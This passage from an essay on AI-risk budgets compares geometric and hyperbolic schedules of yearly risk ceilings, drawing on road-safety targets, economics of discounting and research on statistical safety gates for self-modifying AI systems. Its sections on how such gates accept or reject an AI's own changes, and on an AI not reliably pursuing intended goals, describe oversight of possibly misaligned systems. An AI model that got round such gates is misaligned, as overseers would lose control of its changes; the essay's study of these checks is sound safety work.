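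Such cuts are possible. The council found that Poland reduced road deaths by 43% between 2019 and 2025, or about 9% a year. But most countries have reduced them much more slowly, and the European Commission blames several problems that a better schedule wouldn't solve. Many governments lack traffic police, speed cameras and dedicated budgets. Some drivers resist the rules, and in extreme cases people have set fire to speed cameras. People also own more cars and drive further, so road safety has to improve just to keep deaths constant.

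The EU responded to each missed target by setting another one from a new starting level. It never required the next decade to make up the shortfall. For the current target it chose 2019 as the baseline, so halving means 11,400 deaths in 2030. A baseline of 2020 would have meant 9,400, although it would also have treated an abnormal pandemic year as the norm. Had the EU met its first two targets, deaths would have fallen to about 12,900 by 2020. Even if it meets the third, it will therefore reach a similar level about ten years late. (These comparisons are rough, because the EU's membership has changed.)

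Targets for a single year also leave out deaths in the years before it. If deaths had fallen by 6.1% every year from 2019, about 110,000 people would have died on EU roads from 2020 to 2025. The actual number was about 119,000, despite the low figure for 2020. The EU could still meet its 2030 target without compensating for those roughly 8,500 extra deaths, for example by making very large cuts in the last few years. Under a lifetime total for AI risk, however, society would have to subtract the extra risk from the budget for later years.

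## Evidence from AI systems that update themselves under a fixed error budget

Some AI systems propose changes to their own settings, code or training and keep the changes that pass a test. A test can be wrong, and the mistake may stay in the system and influence later proposals. Researchers have therefore set a fixed limit on the total probability of error over all future tests and divided it into shrinking shares, much as a regulator might divide a lifetime total into yearly ceilings. These schedules count tests instead of years, so a system that runs a thousand tests in a day goes through as many steps as yearly ceilings would in a thousand years. Most of the errors they limit are also far less serious than a catastrophe.

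### How the guarantee works

Wu and colleagues named Statistical Gödel Machines after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data, so their framework requires statistical evidence instead.

Before each test, the framework freezes the proposed change and reserves a share of the error budget. It then compares the changed system with the current one on fresh data and adopts the change only if the evidence meets the threshold set by that share. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share. The system cannot alter the test or the record of how much of the budget has been used.

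Let *α*ₖ be the share of the error budget *δ* given to test *k*. If the proposed change is not an improvement, the test must have a probability of at most *α*ₖ of accepting it, whatever happened in earlier tests. The probability of ever making such a mistake is then at most *α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + …, so the shares must sum to *δ* or less to guarantee that it stays within the budget. The tests don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

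The proof works for any shares with a finite sum, including geometric ones. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues use the hyperbolic shares *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). If the maximum number of tests *K* is known, they suggest equal shares of *δ*/*K* as one option.

The guarantee covers changes that fail to improve the system's average score, and Wu and colleagues state that it does not limit catastrophic losses. A change that raises the average score counts as an improvement even if it adds a small chance of disaster, and the errors include harmless changes that have no effect.

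### What the budget costs in experiments

Wu and colleagues tried the framework on a program that calculates integrals. The program has seven settings, and its score is the share of 36 problems that it solves accurately enough. Each run started from a fairly coarse setting and included 40 proposed changes. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs for four acceptance rules. "Screening" means a quick check on eight paired comparisons, and the two testing rules apply a longer test to changes that pass.

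| Rule | Runs with a non-improving update | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Each test has a 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| All tests share a 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but shrinking the shares of the error budget did not add any benefit. A constant 5% error rate also prevented every mistake, and it needed slightly fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even screening alone led to no mistakes, and the shared budget needed three times as much computation to reach the same score.

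The shared budget reduced errors in a simulation with artificial changes of known effect. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs included a non-improving update, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test had a 5% error rate. However, almost all the errors the shared budget avoided were updates with no effect, and harmful updates were very rare under both rules.

The shared budget also blocked useful changes. In one setting where the best changes were large, the system accepted 5.0 improvements per run under the shared budget, compared with 5.4 at the constant error rate. Where the best changes were small, it accepted only 0.3 instead of 1.3.

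Small improvements become harder to confirm as later tests get smaller shares of the error budget. At a 5% error rate, the test in this simulation accepts a particular small improvement 29% of the time. By the tenth test under the shared budget, the permitted error rate is 0.045% and the test accepts the same improvement only 4.6% of the time, falling to 1% by the fortieth. Even the best possible test using the same 512 observations would raise these rates only to 14.6% and 4%.

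These experiments compare a hyperbolic budget with a constant error rate, not with a geometric budget. They therefore show the downside of a falling schedule, but not which kind of decline has the smaller downside.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can keep improving indefinitely within a finite risk budget. A "gate" accepts or rejects each proposed change. Its error rate *δ*ₙ is the probability that it accepts change *n* if that change is unsafe, and its pass rate is the probability that it accepts change *n* if that change is safe. Scrivens wants the error rates to have a finite sum, so that total risk is limited, and the pass rates to have an infinite sum, so that useful changes never run out.

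Scrivens proves that a gate cannot meet both conditions on a power-law schedule if it classifies each change by measurable features and safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. The pass rate is then at most *Cδ*ₙ^*β*, where *C* is a constant and *β* is less than 1. If *δ*ₙ falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*p*, this bound falls in proportion to 1/*n*^(*pβ*). For any *p* above 1, Scrivens's assumptions allow a *β* close enough to 1 that *pβ* is also above 1, so the pass rates have a finite sum.

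The same argument applies to geometric decline, because a geometric sequence raised to the power *β* is still geometric. Under either schedule, a classifier gate would therefore be expected to accept only a finite number of safe changes, however long it ran.

This proof does not cover error rates proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*). Their sum is finite, but it becomes infinite when each rate is raised to a power below 1, so the limit on the pass rates no longer guarantees that the pass rates have a finite sum. Scrivens accepts that the best possible classifier could in principle meet both conditions on such a schedule.

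### Pass rates on the two schedules

The pass rate depends on how well the gate can tell safe changes from unsafe ones. Suppose it gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width. The separation Δ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The best possible pass rate is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*δ*) + Δ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

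The worked example's yearly ceilings can serve as error rates for a gate that tests one change a year. The table shows the resulting pass rates for safe changes.

| Separation | Year 1, both schedules | Year 50, geometric | Year 50, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.035% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 82% | 35% | 48% |

At a separation of 1, the gate accepts more than three times as many safe changes in year 50 under the hyperbolic schedule as under the geometric one. In year 10, when the geometric ceiling is higher, it accepts 0.7% of safe changes under the hyperbolic schedule and 0.9% under the geometric one. If one safe change arrived every year forever, the expected total accepted would be about 0.24 under the geometric schedule and 0.33 under the hyperbolic one. Both totals are so low that improving the gate's separation matters far more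 than the choice of schedule.

These figures treat the ceiling as the error rate for changes that are unsafe. If only one in a hundred proposed changes were unsafe, the gate's error rate could be a hundred times as high for the same overall risk. At a separation of 1, the year-50 pass rates would then be about 1.2% and 3.7%. But a regulator could rely on this only if it knew what share of the proposed changes were unsafe.

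### Equal shares over a known horizon

If the number of changes is known in advance, Scrivens proves that giving each change the same error rate maximises the expected number of safe changes accepted. Doubling the error rate for one change less than doubles its pass rate, so moving some of the error budget from a change with a high error rate to one with a low error rate raises that expected number.

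In the worked example, spreading the 1% total equally over a century would allow an error rate of 0.01% a year. With one safe change a year and a separation of 1, the gate would accept about 0.33 changes over the century, compared with 0.25 on the hyperbolic schedule and 0.24 on the geometric one. But the equal schedule would leave nothing for the following century.

Even equal shares allow few improvements. At a separation of 1, with error rates that add up to 1, Scrivens calculates a ceiling of 9 accepted improvements in 100 steps, 33 in 10,000 and 87 in a million. If the error rates add up to only 1%, the lifetime total in the worked example, the same formula gives a ceiling of about two accepted improvements in a million steps.

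Separation may be much lower in practice. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated robots. At those values, the ceiling over a million steps falls from 87 accepted improvements to between one and two.

In the same paper, Scrivens tested eighteen classifier gates on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot, and none met the two conditions. One fixed gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes on average. Another gate, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Most of the gates failed because their error rates stayed too high for their sum to be finite, so the experiments provide little evidence about a gate that follows a planned decline.

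### When the limit does not apply

Scrivens lists several exceptions. A gate can be perfect if safe and unsafe changes do not overlap, and engineers can sometimes ensure this by restricting the changes a system may make. The proof may not apply to systems with discrete rather than continuous settings. A system that stays well away from anything dangerous may not need a gate. A classifier may also be good enough for a short series of changes, such as 100 or fewer with a generous budget.

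The main proof also assumes that the gate never gets better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence their kind of test needs. For an improvement of average size *μ*, a simple test with error rate *α* accepts it with a probability of at least 1 − *β* if the number of observations exceeds

(2/*μ*²)(√ln(1/*α*) + √ln(1/*β*))²

Here *β* is the chance of missing the improvement, not the exponent in Scrivens's proof. The table applies the formula to the worked example's ceilings, assuming one test a year. It shows how many observations, relative to year 1, are enough for at least an even chance of accepting a given improvement.

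| Year | Geometric | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 11 times | 2.0 times |

A falling error rate therefore doesn't have to end improvement if testers can keep gathering more evidence. The number of observations needed eventually grows in proportion to time on the geometric schedule, but only with the logarithm of time on the hyperbolic one. This is one of the clearest technical advantages of a power law. It assumes that the improvements stay the same size, since halving their size quadruples the evidence needed, and that people can test for the danger repeatedly without causing it.

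Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence in each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite under any schedule with a finite total. This includes 1/(*n* ln² *n*), which falls outside Scrivens's proof only because bell curves occasionally produce extremely strong evidence. The upper bound on accepted changes is too large to give a useful estimate of when improvement would stop. For tests with 512 observations, it is the error budget multiplied by 2⁵¹².

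Scrivens's own solution is to replace the classifier with a mathematical proof of safety, which has an error rate of zero and so uses none of the budget. The simplest version starts from a system known to be safe by some margin. If a small change to its parameters can alter its behaviour only by a limited amount, every system within a certain distance of it is also safe, and the gate accepts only those.

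Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 changes tested within that distance were safe, but only in the sense that the model's text predictions did not become much worse. Scrivens had also estimated, not proved, how quickly the model's behaviour could change. Of 100 changes tested outside the distance, 92 were also safe, so the rule rejects many harmless changes. A system that keeps improving will eventually reach the edge of the proven region, where someone has to verify it again.

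### Slower sequences and adaptive budgets

Tian and Ramdas found that slow declines suit an endless stream of hypothesis tests. They use the same formula as Scrivens for the chance of detecting a real effect. The table uses this formula with a total error budget of 20% and real effects four standard deviations in size, a setting from their simulations.

| Shares proportional to | Chance of detection, test 1 | Test 1,000 |
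|---|---|---|
| 1/*k*^1.1 | 97% | 39% |
| 1/*k*² | 99.8% | 12% |
| 1/*k*³ | 99.9% | 1.1% |

For effects this strong, the slowly declining schedule loses very little on the first test and gains a great deal by the thousandth. The early loss would be larger for weaker effects.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses an even slower decline in a design for AI agents that modify their own instructions and tools. From a total error budget *δ*, test *k* receives *δ*/(3.39 *k* ln²(*k* + 1)). The first test still receives 61% of the budget, but 2% remains after a million tests, compared with a millionth under *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). No schedule is the slowest possible, because another logarithmic factor can always slow the decline further while keeping the total finite.

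The constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly *δ*. Sengupta points out that with "the obvious choice" of 2, they would add up to 1.69 times *δ*. A regulator could easily make the same mistake, because a schedule with a finite total can still have the wrong total.

Sengupta has not yet shown how such a schedule performs in practice. Two strong AI models solved four or five more of 52 programming problems with Sengupta's design, but Sengupta left out the test that controls changes to the agent's instructions and tools because it took too long. Sengupta also has not proved that the error limit holds when an agent's own changes alter the data used to judge it.

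Another approach lets the results determine how much of the budget each test uses. Under Tian and Ramdas's ADDIS-Spending method, only results in an ambiguous middle range use up the budget. Promising results don't, and neither do very weak ones, which the method discards. In simulations with a 20% budget, it found many more real effects than a fixed schedule. Two simpler refinements barely helped, and *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, also describes their gains as usually minor.

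ADDIS-Spending assumes that tests are independent or that only tests close together in time affect one another. Successive updates to an AI system often break this assumption because each builds on earlier ones. A fixed schedule doesn't need the assumption, but it detects fewer real effects.

### Updates to medical AI and coding agents

Medical regulators face a practical version of this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which cannot change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies update medical AI under rules agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what those rules should be.

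They were particularly concerned about "bio-creep", in which a series of apparently acceptable updates gradually makes a product worse. For example, if a rule accepts any update that scores at most one percentage point below the current version on some measure of accuracy, ten updates that each follow the rule could lower that measure by ten points. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that tested every update at the same error rate. Rules that limited errors over the whole series controlled it while still approving most of the useful updates.

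Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with showing that approvals become less likely as the error budget is depleted, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". Patients would then miss out on better software because the manufacturer had used up its budget on earlier tests. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that this kind of error control holds only if the data always come from the same distribution. Hospitals and their patients change over the years, and so would the conditions under which a regulator measures AI risk.

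In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how many good updates a strict test can reject. They study agents that change their own prompts, code and tools while the language model stays the same. They limit the total error over a fixed number of steps but don't prescribe how to divide it among the steps.

In an experiment on data-science programming problems, the agents proposed 288 changes. When the researchers ran each version three more times on separate problems, about a third of the changes met their target for improvement, although the estimates were imprecise. Only two had passed the original test. Extra runs confirmed that at least one of the rejected changes was a real improvement on those problems. Its estimated benefit in the original test was almost three times the required level, but there was too little data to be sure.

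Testers need more evidence as a system approaches a perfect score, because the remaining improvements are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of test runs needed in the worst case, and this bound at least doubles when the distance to a perfect score halves. For the same halving, their own method needs about four times as many observations of each kind. On a falling schedule, testers would have to run these extra tests while the permitted error rate was also shrinking.

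## Choosing between the schedules

The choice between the geometric and hyperbolic schedules depends on how quickly society can reduce risk now and how much it trusts later generations to keep reducing it.

### The best case for each schedule

The geometric schedule is easy to announce and audit. "Ten percent lower every year" is a complete rule, and anyone who knows two consecutive ceilings can check it. The schedule also allows nearly all of its total lifetime risk within the first few decades, so the generation that adopts it achieves most of the reduction in risk. Later institutions would still have to keep risk close to zero, but they would not have to manage a slow decline for centuries.

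A new regulator can also restart the geometric schedule without changing it, because every ceiling is a tenth of the remaining budget. Restarting the hyperbolic schedule raises the ceiling. After ten years, the remaining budget is 0.474% and the next ceiling is 0.0237%. A regulator that treated year 11 as year 1 would allow a tenth of the remaining budget, or 0.0474%, which is twice as much. Restarting every year would turn the hyperbolic schedule into the geometric one, because every ceiling would then be a tenth of the remaining budget.

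*Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse*, by Hepburn, describes a more serious version of this problem. Hyperbolic discounting gives later years less weight, but the drop from one year to the next shrinks further into the future. A planner who discounts this way, always starting from the present date, keeps revising the plan. If the planner doesn't foresee the revisions, a renewable resource can collapse when its stock is already near the minimum it needs to survive. Restarting a power-law schedule would bring forward risk reserved for later, but it would not exhaust the risk budget, which has no such minimum. A law that adopts a power-law schedule should therefore fix the starting date.

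The main advantage of the power-law schedule is a lower running total when both schedules start at the same ceiling, which makes it the safer choice no matter when the danger ends. If AI risk disappeared for good after 30 years, society would have accepted a total risk of 0.77% on the hyperbolic schedule and 0.96% on the geometric one. If risk stayed at the ceiling throughout, someone who would otherwise live through the whole first century would lose an average of about 0.78 years of life under the hyperbolic schedule and 0.91 under the geometric one, a difference of about seven weeks. The power-law schedule also requires smaller cuts as time passes and becomes more tolerant of missed years.

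These benefits depend on the steep early cuts, which start at 18%. A society that could cut risk by 18% every year would do better with a geometric schedule at that rate, which has a lifetime total of only 0.56%. The hyperbolic schedule suits a society that can make large cuts while easy safety improvements remain and only small ones later. If a society can cut risk by about the same percentage each year, the geometric schedule fits better.

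### Spending a fixed stock over time

Economists study a similar choice as the "cake-eating problem", in which someone must decide how much of a cake that never spoils to eat each day. According to *The Cake-Eating Problem*, a set of lecture notes, the problem contains the basic mathematics of modern growth models. Here the cake is the lifetime total, and eating some of it means letting people build and use AI systems that carry a risk.

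The standard solution assumes constant discounting and isoelastic benefit. Constant discounting means that each year's benefits count for a fixed percentage less than the previous year's. Isoelastic benefit means that the value of slightly raising a ceiling *r* is proportional to *r*^(−*η*), where *η* is a constant called the elasticity. Halving the ceiling therefore multiplies this value by 2^*η*, which is 2 if *η* is 1 and 4 if *η* is 2.

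On the best schedule, moving a little permitted risk from one year to the next brings no gain. If each year counts *d* times as much as the year before, then

*r*ₙ^(−*η*) = *d* × *r*ₙ₊₁^(−*η*)

and therefore

*r*ₙ₊₁ = *d*^(1/*η*) × *r*ₙ

The best schedule is geometric, with each ceiling the same fraction of the one before. With a continuous discount rate *ρ*, the ceiling declines at rate *ρ*/*η*. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) derives a version of this condition for several players who share a non-renewable resource.

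Conventional values give a much slower decline than the worked example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a discount rate of 2% and an elasticity of 1.5, which they describe as central estimates from macroeconomics. With these values, the ceiling would fall by 1.3% a year, and a lifetime total of 1% would allow a first ceiling of only 0.013%. To justify cutting the ceiling by 10% a year with the same elasticity, a regulator would have to count each year's benefits 14.6% less than the previous year's. The comparison is rough, because these values describe ordinary consumption, and nobody has measured how the benefits of AI depend on the risk that regulators permit.

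Hyperbolic discounting leads to a power law instead. If benefits after *t* years have a weight of (1 + *t*/*τ*)^(−*s*), where *s* controls how fast the weight falls, the best ceiling is proportional to

(1 + *t*/*τ*)^(−*s*/*η*)

The exponent is *s*/*η*, so the total is finite only if *s* exceeds *η*. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, *s* is 1. An elasticity *η* of 1/2 and a *τ* of ten years then give the smooth form of the worked hyperbolic schedule. An elasticity of 1 gives harmonic ceilings, whose total exceeds any finite budget.

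Without discounting, no schedule is best. Mitra and Sorger attribute this result to a 1967 paper by Gale on the cake-eating problem. Any schedule that uses up a finite total over endless time must give some years higher ceilings than others, and a planner can always improve it by evening out two unequal years. The only schedule with equal ceilings sets them all to zero, which is the worst choice. With a known end date, a best schedule does exist, because the planner can divide the total equally.

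Competition also removes it, but uses up the budget much faster. Mitra and Sorger show that two or more players who take from the same stock can reach a stable pattern of use even if none of them discounts the future. By their formula, two identical players with an elasticity of 1/3 would together take 76% of the remaining stock in every period. If two countries drew on a shared 1% risk budget this way each year, they would use 0.76% in the first year and 0.18% in the second. This pattern is also geometric, but far steeper than either country would want if it controlled the budget alone. A regulator that covers several countries or companies should therefore divide each year's ceiling among them.

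### Discounting later people's risk

Many economists think it is wrong to give later people less weight because of when they live. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) quotes Ramsey, who called the practice "ethically indefensible", and Harrod, who called it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". On this view, a catastrophe in year 100 is as bad for its victims as one in year 1 would be for its own, so a regulator can't defend a long tail of risk by arguing that later victims matter less.

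One reply is that the timing of a catastrophe matters even if everyone counts equally. A catastrophe in year 1 prevents all the life that would have followed, including the 99 years that a catastrophe in year 100 would have spared. This is a reason to postpone risk, and so to prefer the hyperbolic schedule when both schedules start at the same ceiling.

Another reply supports falling ceilings in general. Weitzman rejects discounting for time alone but still takes into account that economic growth may leave later generations richer and less needy. Similarly, later engineers may have safer ways to get the benefits of AI, so people then would give up less under a low ceiling than people would today. Discounting the value of permitted risk for this reason gives later people a stricter ceiling, which makes them safer.

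Other reasons for discounting are too weak to support a 10% decline. The discount rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can include the chance that a natural disaster ends civilisation, but they cite an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, that chance alone would justify lowering the ceiling by less than a millionth of its value each year.

Impatience does not always favour taking risks early, either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that a discount rate of 3% a year can make it best to launch superintelligence later if life afterwards would be longer but no better. This is because people would discount the extra centuries heavily, while the danger of dying at launch would keep almost its full weight. If life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour launching earlier.

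A regulator that rejects heavy discounting therefore needs a practical reason to permit most of the risk in the first decades. The obvious reason is that nobody can bring risk down to its long-run level immediately.

### A power law from disagreement

Suppose the members of an expert panel accept a total of 1% but disagree about how fast to spend it. One wants to spend 5% of the remaining budget a year, and another 15%. They could split the budget in half and apply one rule to each half. The combined spending rate would start at 10%. After 20 years, 5% of the fast half and 37% of the slow half would be left, so the combined rate would have fallen to 6.2%. The average of two geometric schedules is therefore not geometric, because its spending rate gradually falls toward that of the slower schedule.

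With a large panel, the average can be exactly hyperbolic. Suppose the members' preferred rates *λ* follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% a year. About 39% of members would then choose a rate below 5%, and 14% would choose one above 20%. Each member's plan leaves *e*^(−*λt*) of the budget after *t* years, and the average over all members is

∫ 10*e*^(−10*λ*) *e*^(−*λt*) d*λ* = 10/(10 + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/10)

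where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the remaining budget on the smooth version of the worked hyperbolic schedule. A regulator could therefore present that schedule as a compromise among people who all want geometric ones.

The spread of opinion determines the exponent. If preferred rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family that includes the exponential one, the ceilings have an exponent of

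*p* = 1 + (mean/standard deviation)²

An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so *p* is 2. If the standard deviation is half the mean, *p* is 5. As the panel approaches agreement, *p* grows without limit and the average schedule approaches the exponential form.

The method comes from research on how to value distant costs and benefits. For *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Their opinions varied so widely that, even if each believed in a constant rate, society's effective rate would decline significantly over time.

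Weitzman's 2009 model starts from an uncertain return on capital with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%. It gives extra weight to futures with low returns, because people would be poorer in them, so extra consumption would matter more. In the main example, this turns the original distribution into an exponential one with a mean of 1.5%. A payment after *t* years then has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.015*t*), which has the same form as the remaining risk budget above. After 200 years the weight is 25%, compared with 0.0006% at a constant 6%.

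Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no social preference within the standard economic framework generally supports Weitzman's averaging method, although Britain, France and Norway use it to evaluate long-term policies. An average risk schedule is also better seen as a political compromise than as the best plan. In the panel above, 37% of members want a rate above 10%, but after 30 years their portions make up less than 2% of the remaining budget, so almost all later risk comes from the portions of members who wanted a slow decline.

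Averaging also suits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. If the panel members disagree about what people today owe future generations, no experiment will settle the question, and splitting the budget is one fair answer. But if they disagree about how fast engineers can make AI safer, evidence from the first decade may show who was right. The regulator should then revise the schedule within the remaining budget instead of following the average for centuries.

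### If the danger comes early

The most dangerous AI systems may arrive within the first few years of any schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

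Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI itself. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they think errors are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

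If they are right, the allowance for the first decade matters most, which favors the hyperbolic schedule. But its advantage is small at first. If both schedules began in January 2027, the geometric one would permit a total of 0.27% by the end of 2029 and the hyperbolic one 0.25%. A regulator could achieve a slightly larger reduction with a geometric schedule that starts at 0.09% instead of 0.1% and falls by 9% a year. For danger that arrives within three years, the level of the first ceiling matters more than the shape of the decline.

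A low early ceiling might also keep society in a dangerous stage longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that spending less time in such a stage can lower the total risk. They calculate that if the current risk is 0.1% a year and growing by 2% a year, jumping ten years ahead would avoid about 1.1 percentage points of cumulative risk.

Yearly ceilings could rule out a temporary increase in risk even if it reduced the total. Suppose existing AI systems create a risk of 0.08% a year and would do so for another 20 years, or 1.6% in all. A faster programme would raise the risk to 0.15% a year for three years and then remove it, for a total of 0.45%. The programme fits within a lifetime total of 1% but breaks both schedules in all three years. A regulator could permit it by letting it use some of the risk allowed in later years. But developers have an obvious motive to promise that a brief period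 of high risk will make everyone safe, so the regulator would need strong evidence before agreeing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when every technology that affects risk speeds up together. They also give an example in which technology accelerates but protective measures do not. Suppose the risk is proportional to (1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^(−2), where the first factor is the danger from technology and the second is the effect of better protection. If *k* is 0.5, risk falls as a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and the total is finite. If faster development raises *k* to 1.5, the exponent drops to 0.5, the total becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If AI capabilities advance faster than safety research, the situation is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration. Lifland and colleagues believe that AI companies are not on track to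 make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals the companies intend, and they want frontier development to pause or slow down.

Developing the same technologies faster may also leave the total risk unchanged, if each one carries a fixed risk when it is first developed. If introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them one by one, faster development raises the total. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high, provided that some risky technology already exists.

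In their model, a planner balances consumption against safety. If the elasticity is above 1, risk rises at first and eventually falls geometrically. If it is exactly 1, risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and if it is below 1, risk settles at a constant level. Catastrophe is certain in the last two cases. In the main simulation, risk starts at about 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and eventually declines by only 0.4% a year. The chance of survival from today onward is 65%, so a society that insists on a lifetime total of 1% is demanding far more safety than this planner would choose.

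### Hybrid schedules

A regulator can combine steep early cuts with a shorter tail by starting on the hyperbolic schedule and switching to a geometric one. Suppose it follows the worked hyperbolic schedule until the yearly cut falls to 5%, which happens after year 30. Fatal airline accidents per flight have declined at about 5% a year in recent years. If every later cut is also 5%, the lifetime total is 0.885%, because the geometric tail uses half of the remaining budget. The other 0.115% is a reserve for missed years or for the discovery that past risk was higher than estimated.

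The regulator could instead use the whole budget by cutting the ceiling by 2.5%, or one fortieth, a year from year 31. The remaining budget is then 40 times the coming year's ceiling, so later annual cuts of this size use up that budget exactly.

| Schedule | Ceiling in year 50 | Ceiling in year 100 | Total permitted after year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.00057% | 0.000003% | 1 in 3.8 million |
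| Hybrid with a 5% tail | 0.0022% | 0.00017% | 1 in 31,000 |
| Hybrid with a 2.5% tail | 0.0036% | 0.0010% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0026% | 0.00076% | 1 in 1,200 |

The 5% hybrid permits the same risk as the hyperbolic schedule for the first 31 years and less in every year after that. Its main drawback is that later generations must keep making 5% cuts instead of ever smaller ones. The 2.5% hybrid is less demanding in the decades after the switch, but it allows more risk in those decades in exchange for a smaller total after the first century.

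The other hybrid is a geometric schedule whose ceiling never falls below a set floor. The floor could be the lowest risk engineers can achieve. It would also avoid ceilings too low for risk assessors to tell whether society was meeting them. But any floor above zero eventually uses up the budget, so the schedule needs an end date.

The regulator also has to budget for the floor from the beginning. If the worked geometric schedule simply stopped falling at 0.001% a year, it would reach that level in year 45 with less than ten years of budget left. Instead, the regulator can set aside the cost of the floor and let only the excess above it decline. For a floor *f*, a first ceiling of 0.1%, a total of 1% and an end date after *N* years, the excess must fall each year by about

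(0.1% − *f*)/(1% − *fN*)

| Floor | End after 100 years | End after 500 years | End after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% a year | 10.1% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| 0.001% a year | 11% | 19.8% | Impossible |

A floor of one in a million a year uses only a tenth of the budget over a thousand years. A floor of one in 100,000 works for a century but allows at most 901 years, and only if risk drops straight to the floor after the first year. If the danger remains at the end date, extending the floor exceeds the promised total. The regulator therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to end, such as a plan to replace the risky systems.

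### A checklist for judging a proposed schedule

- Find out what the ceilings add up to over all time. If the proposal gives a power law, check that its exponent is above 1. If it gives harmonic ceilings or a floor, look for an end date and the evidence behind it.
- For a geometric schedule, check that the yearly cut is at least the first ceiling divided by the total.
- Compare the first ceiling with an estimate of current risk from someone who does not profit from a low figure. Check that both use the same definition of catastrophe.
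- Compare the planned cuts for the first five years with what developers can actually do in that time.
- If an advocate compares two schedules, ask what they match besides the total.
- Look for a written rule about missed years and corrected estimates. It should take the extra risk from later ceilings and rule out simply moving the schedule back.
- For a power law, confirm that the starting date is fixed and that a new regulator cannot restart the count.
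- Ask how countries and companies will share each year's ceiling, and who will measure the risk that each of them creates.
- Ask whether a regulator may exceed a ceiling briefly to reduce the total, what evidence it would need and which later ceilings would pay for the excess.
- Identify who would enforce the ceilings in 50 years. If there is no convincing answer, prefer a schedule that needs less from them, or a smaller total.
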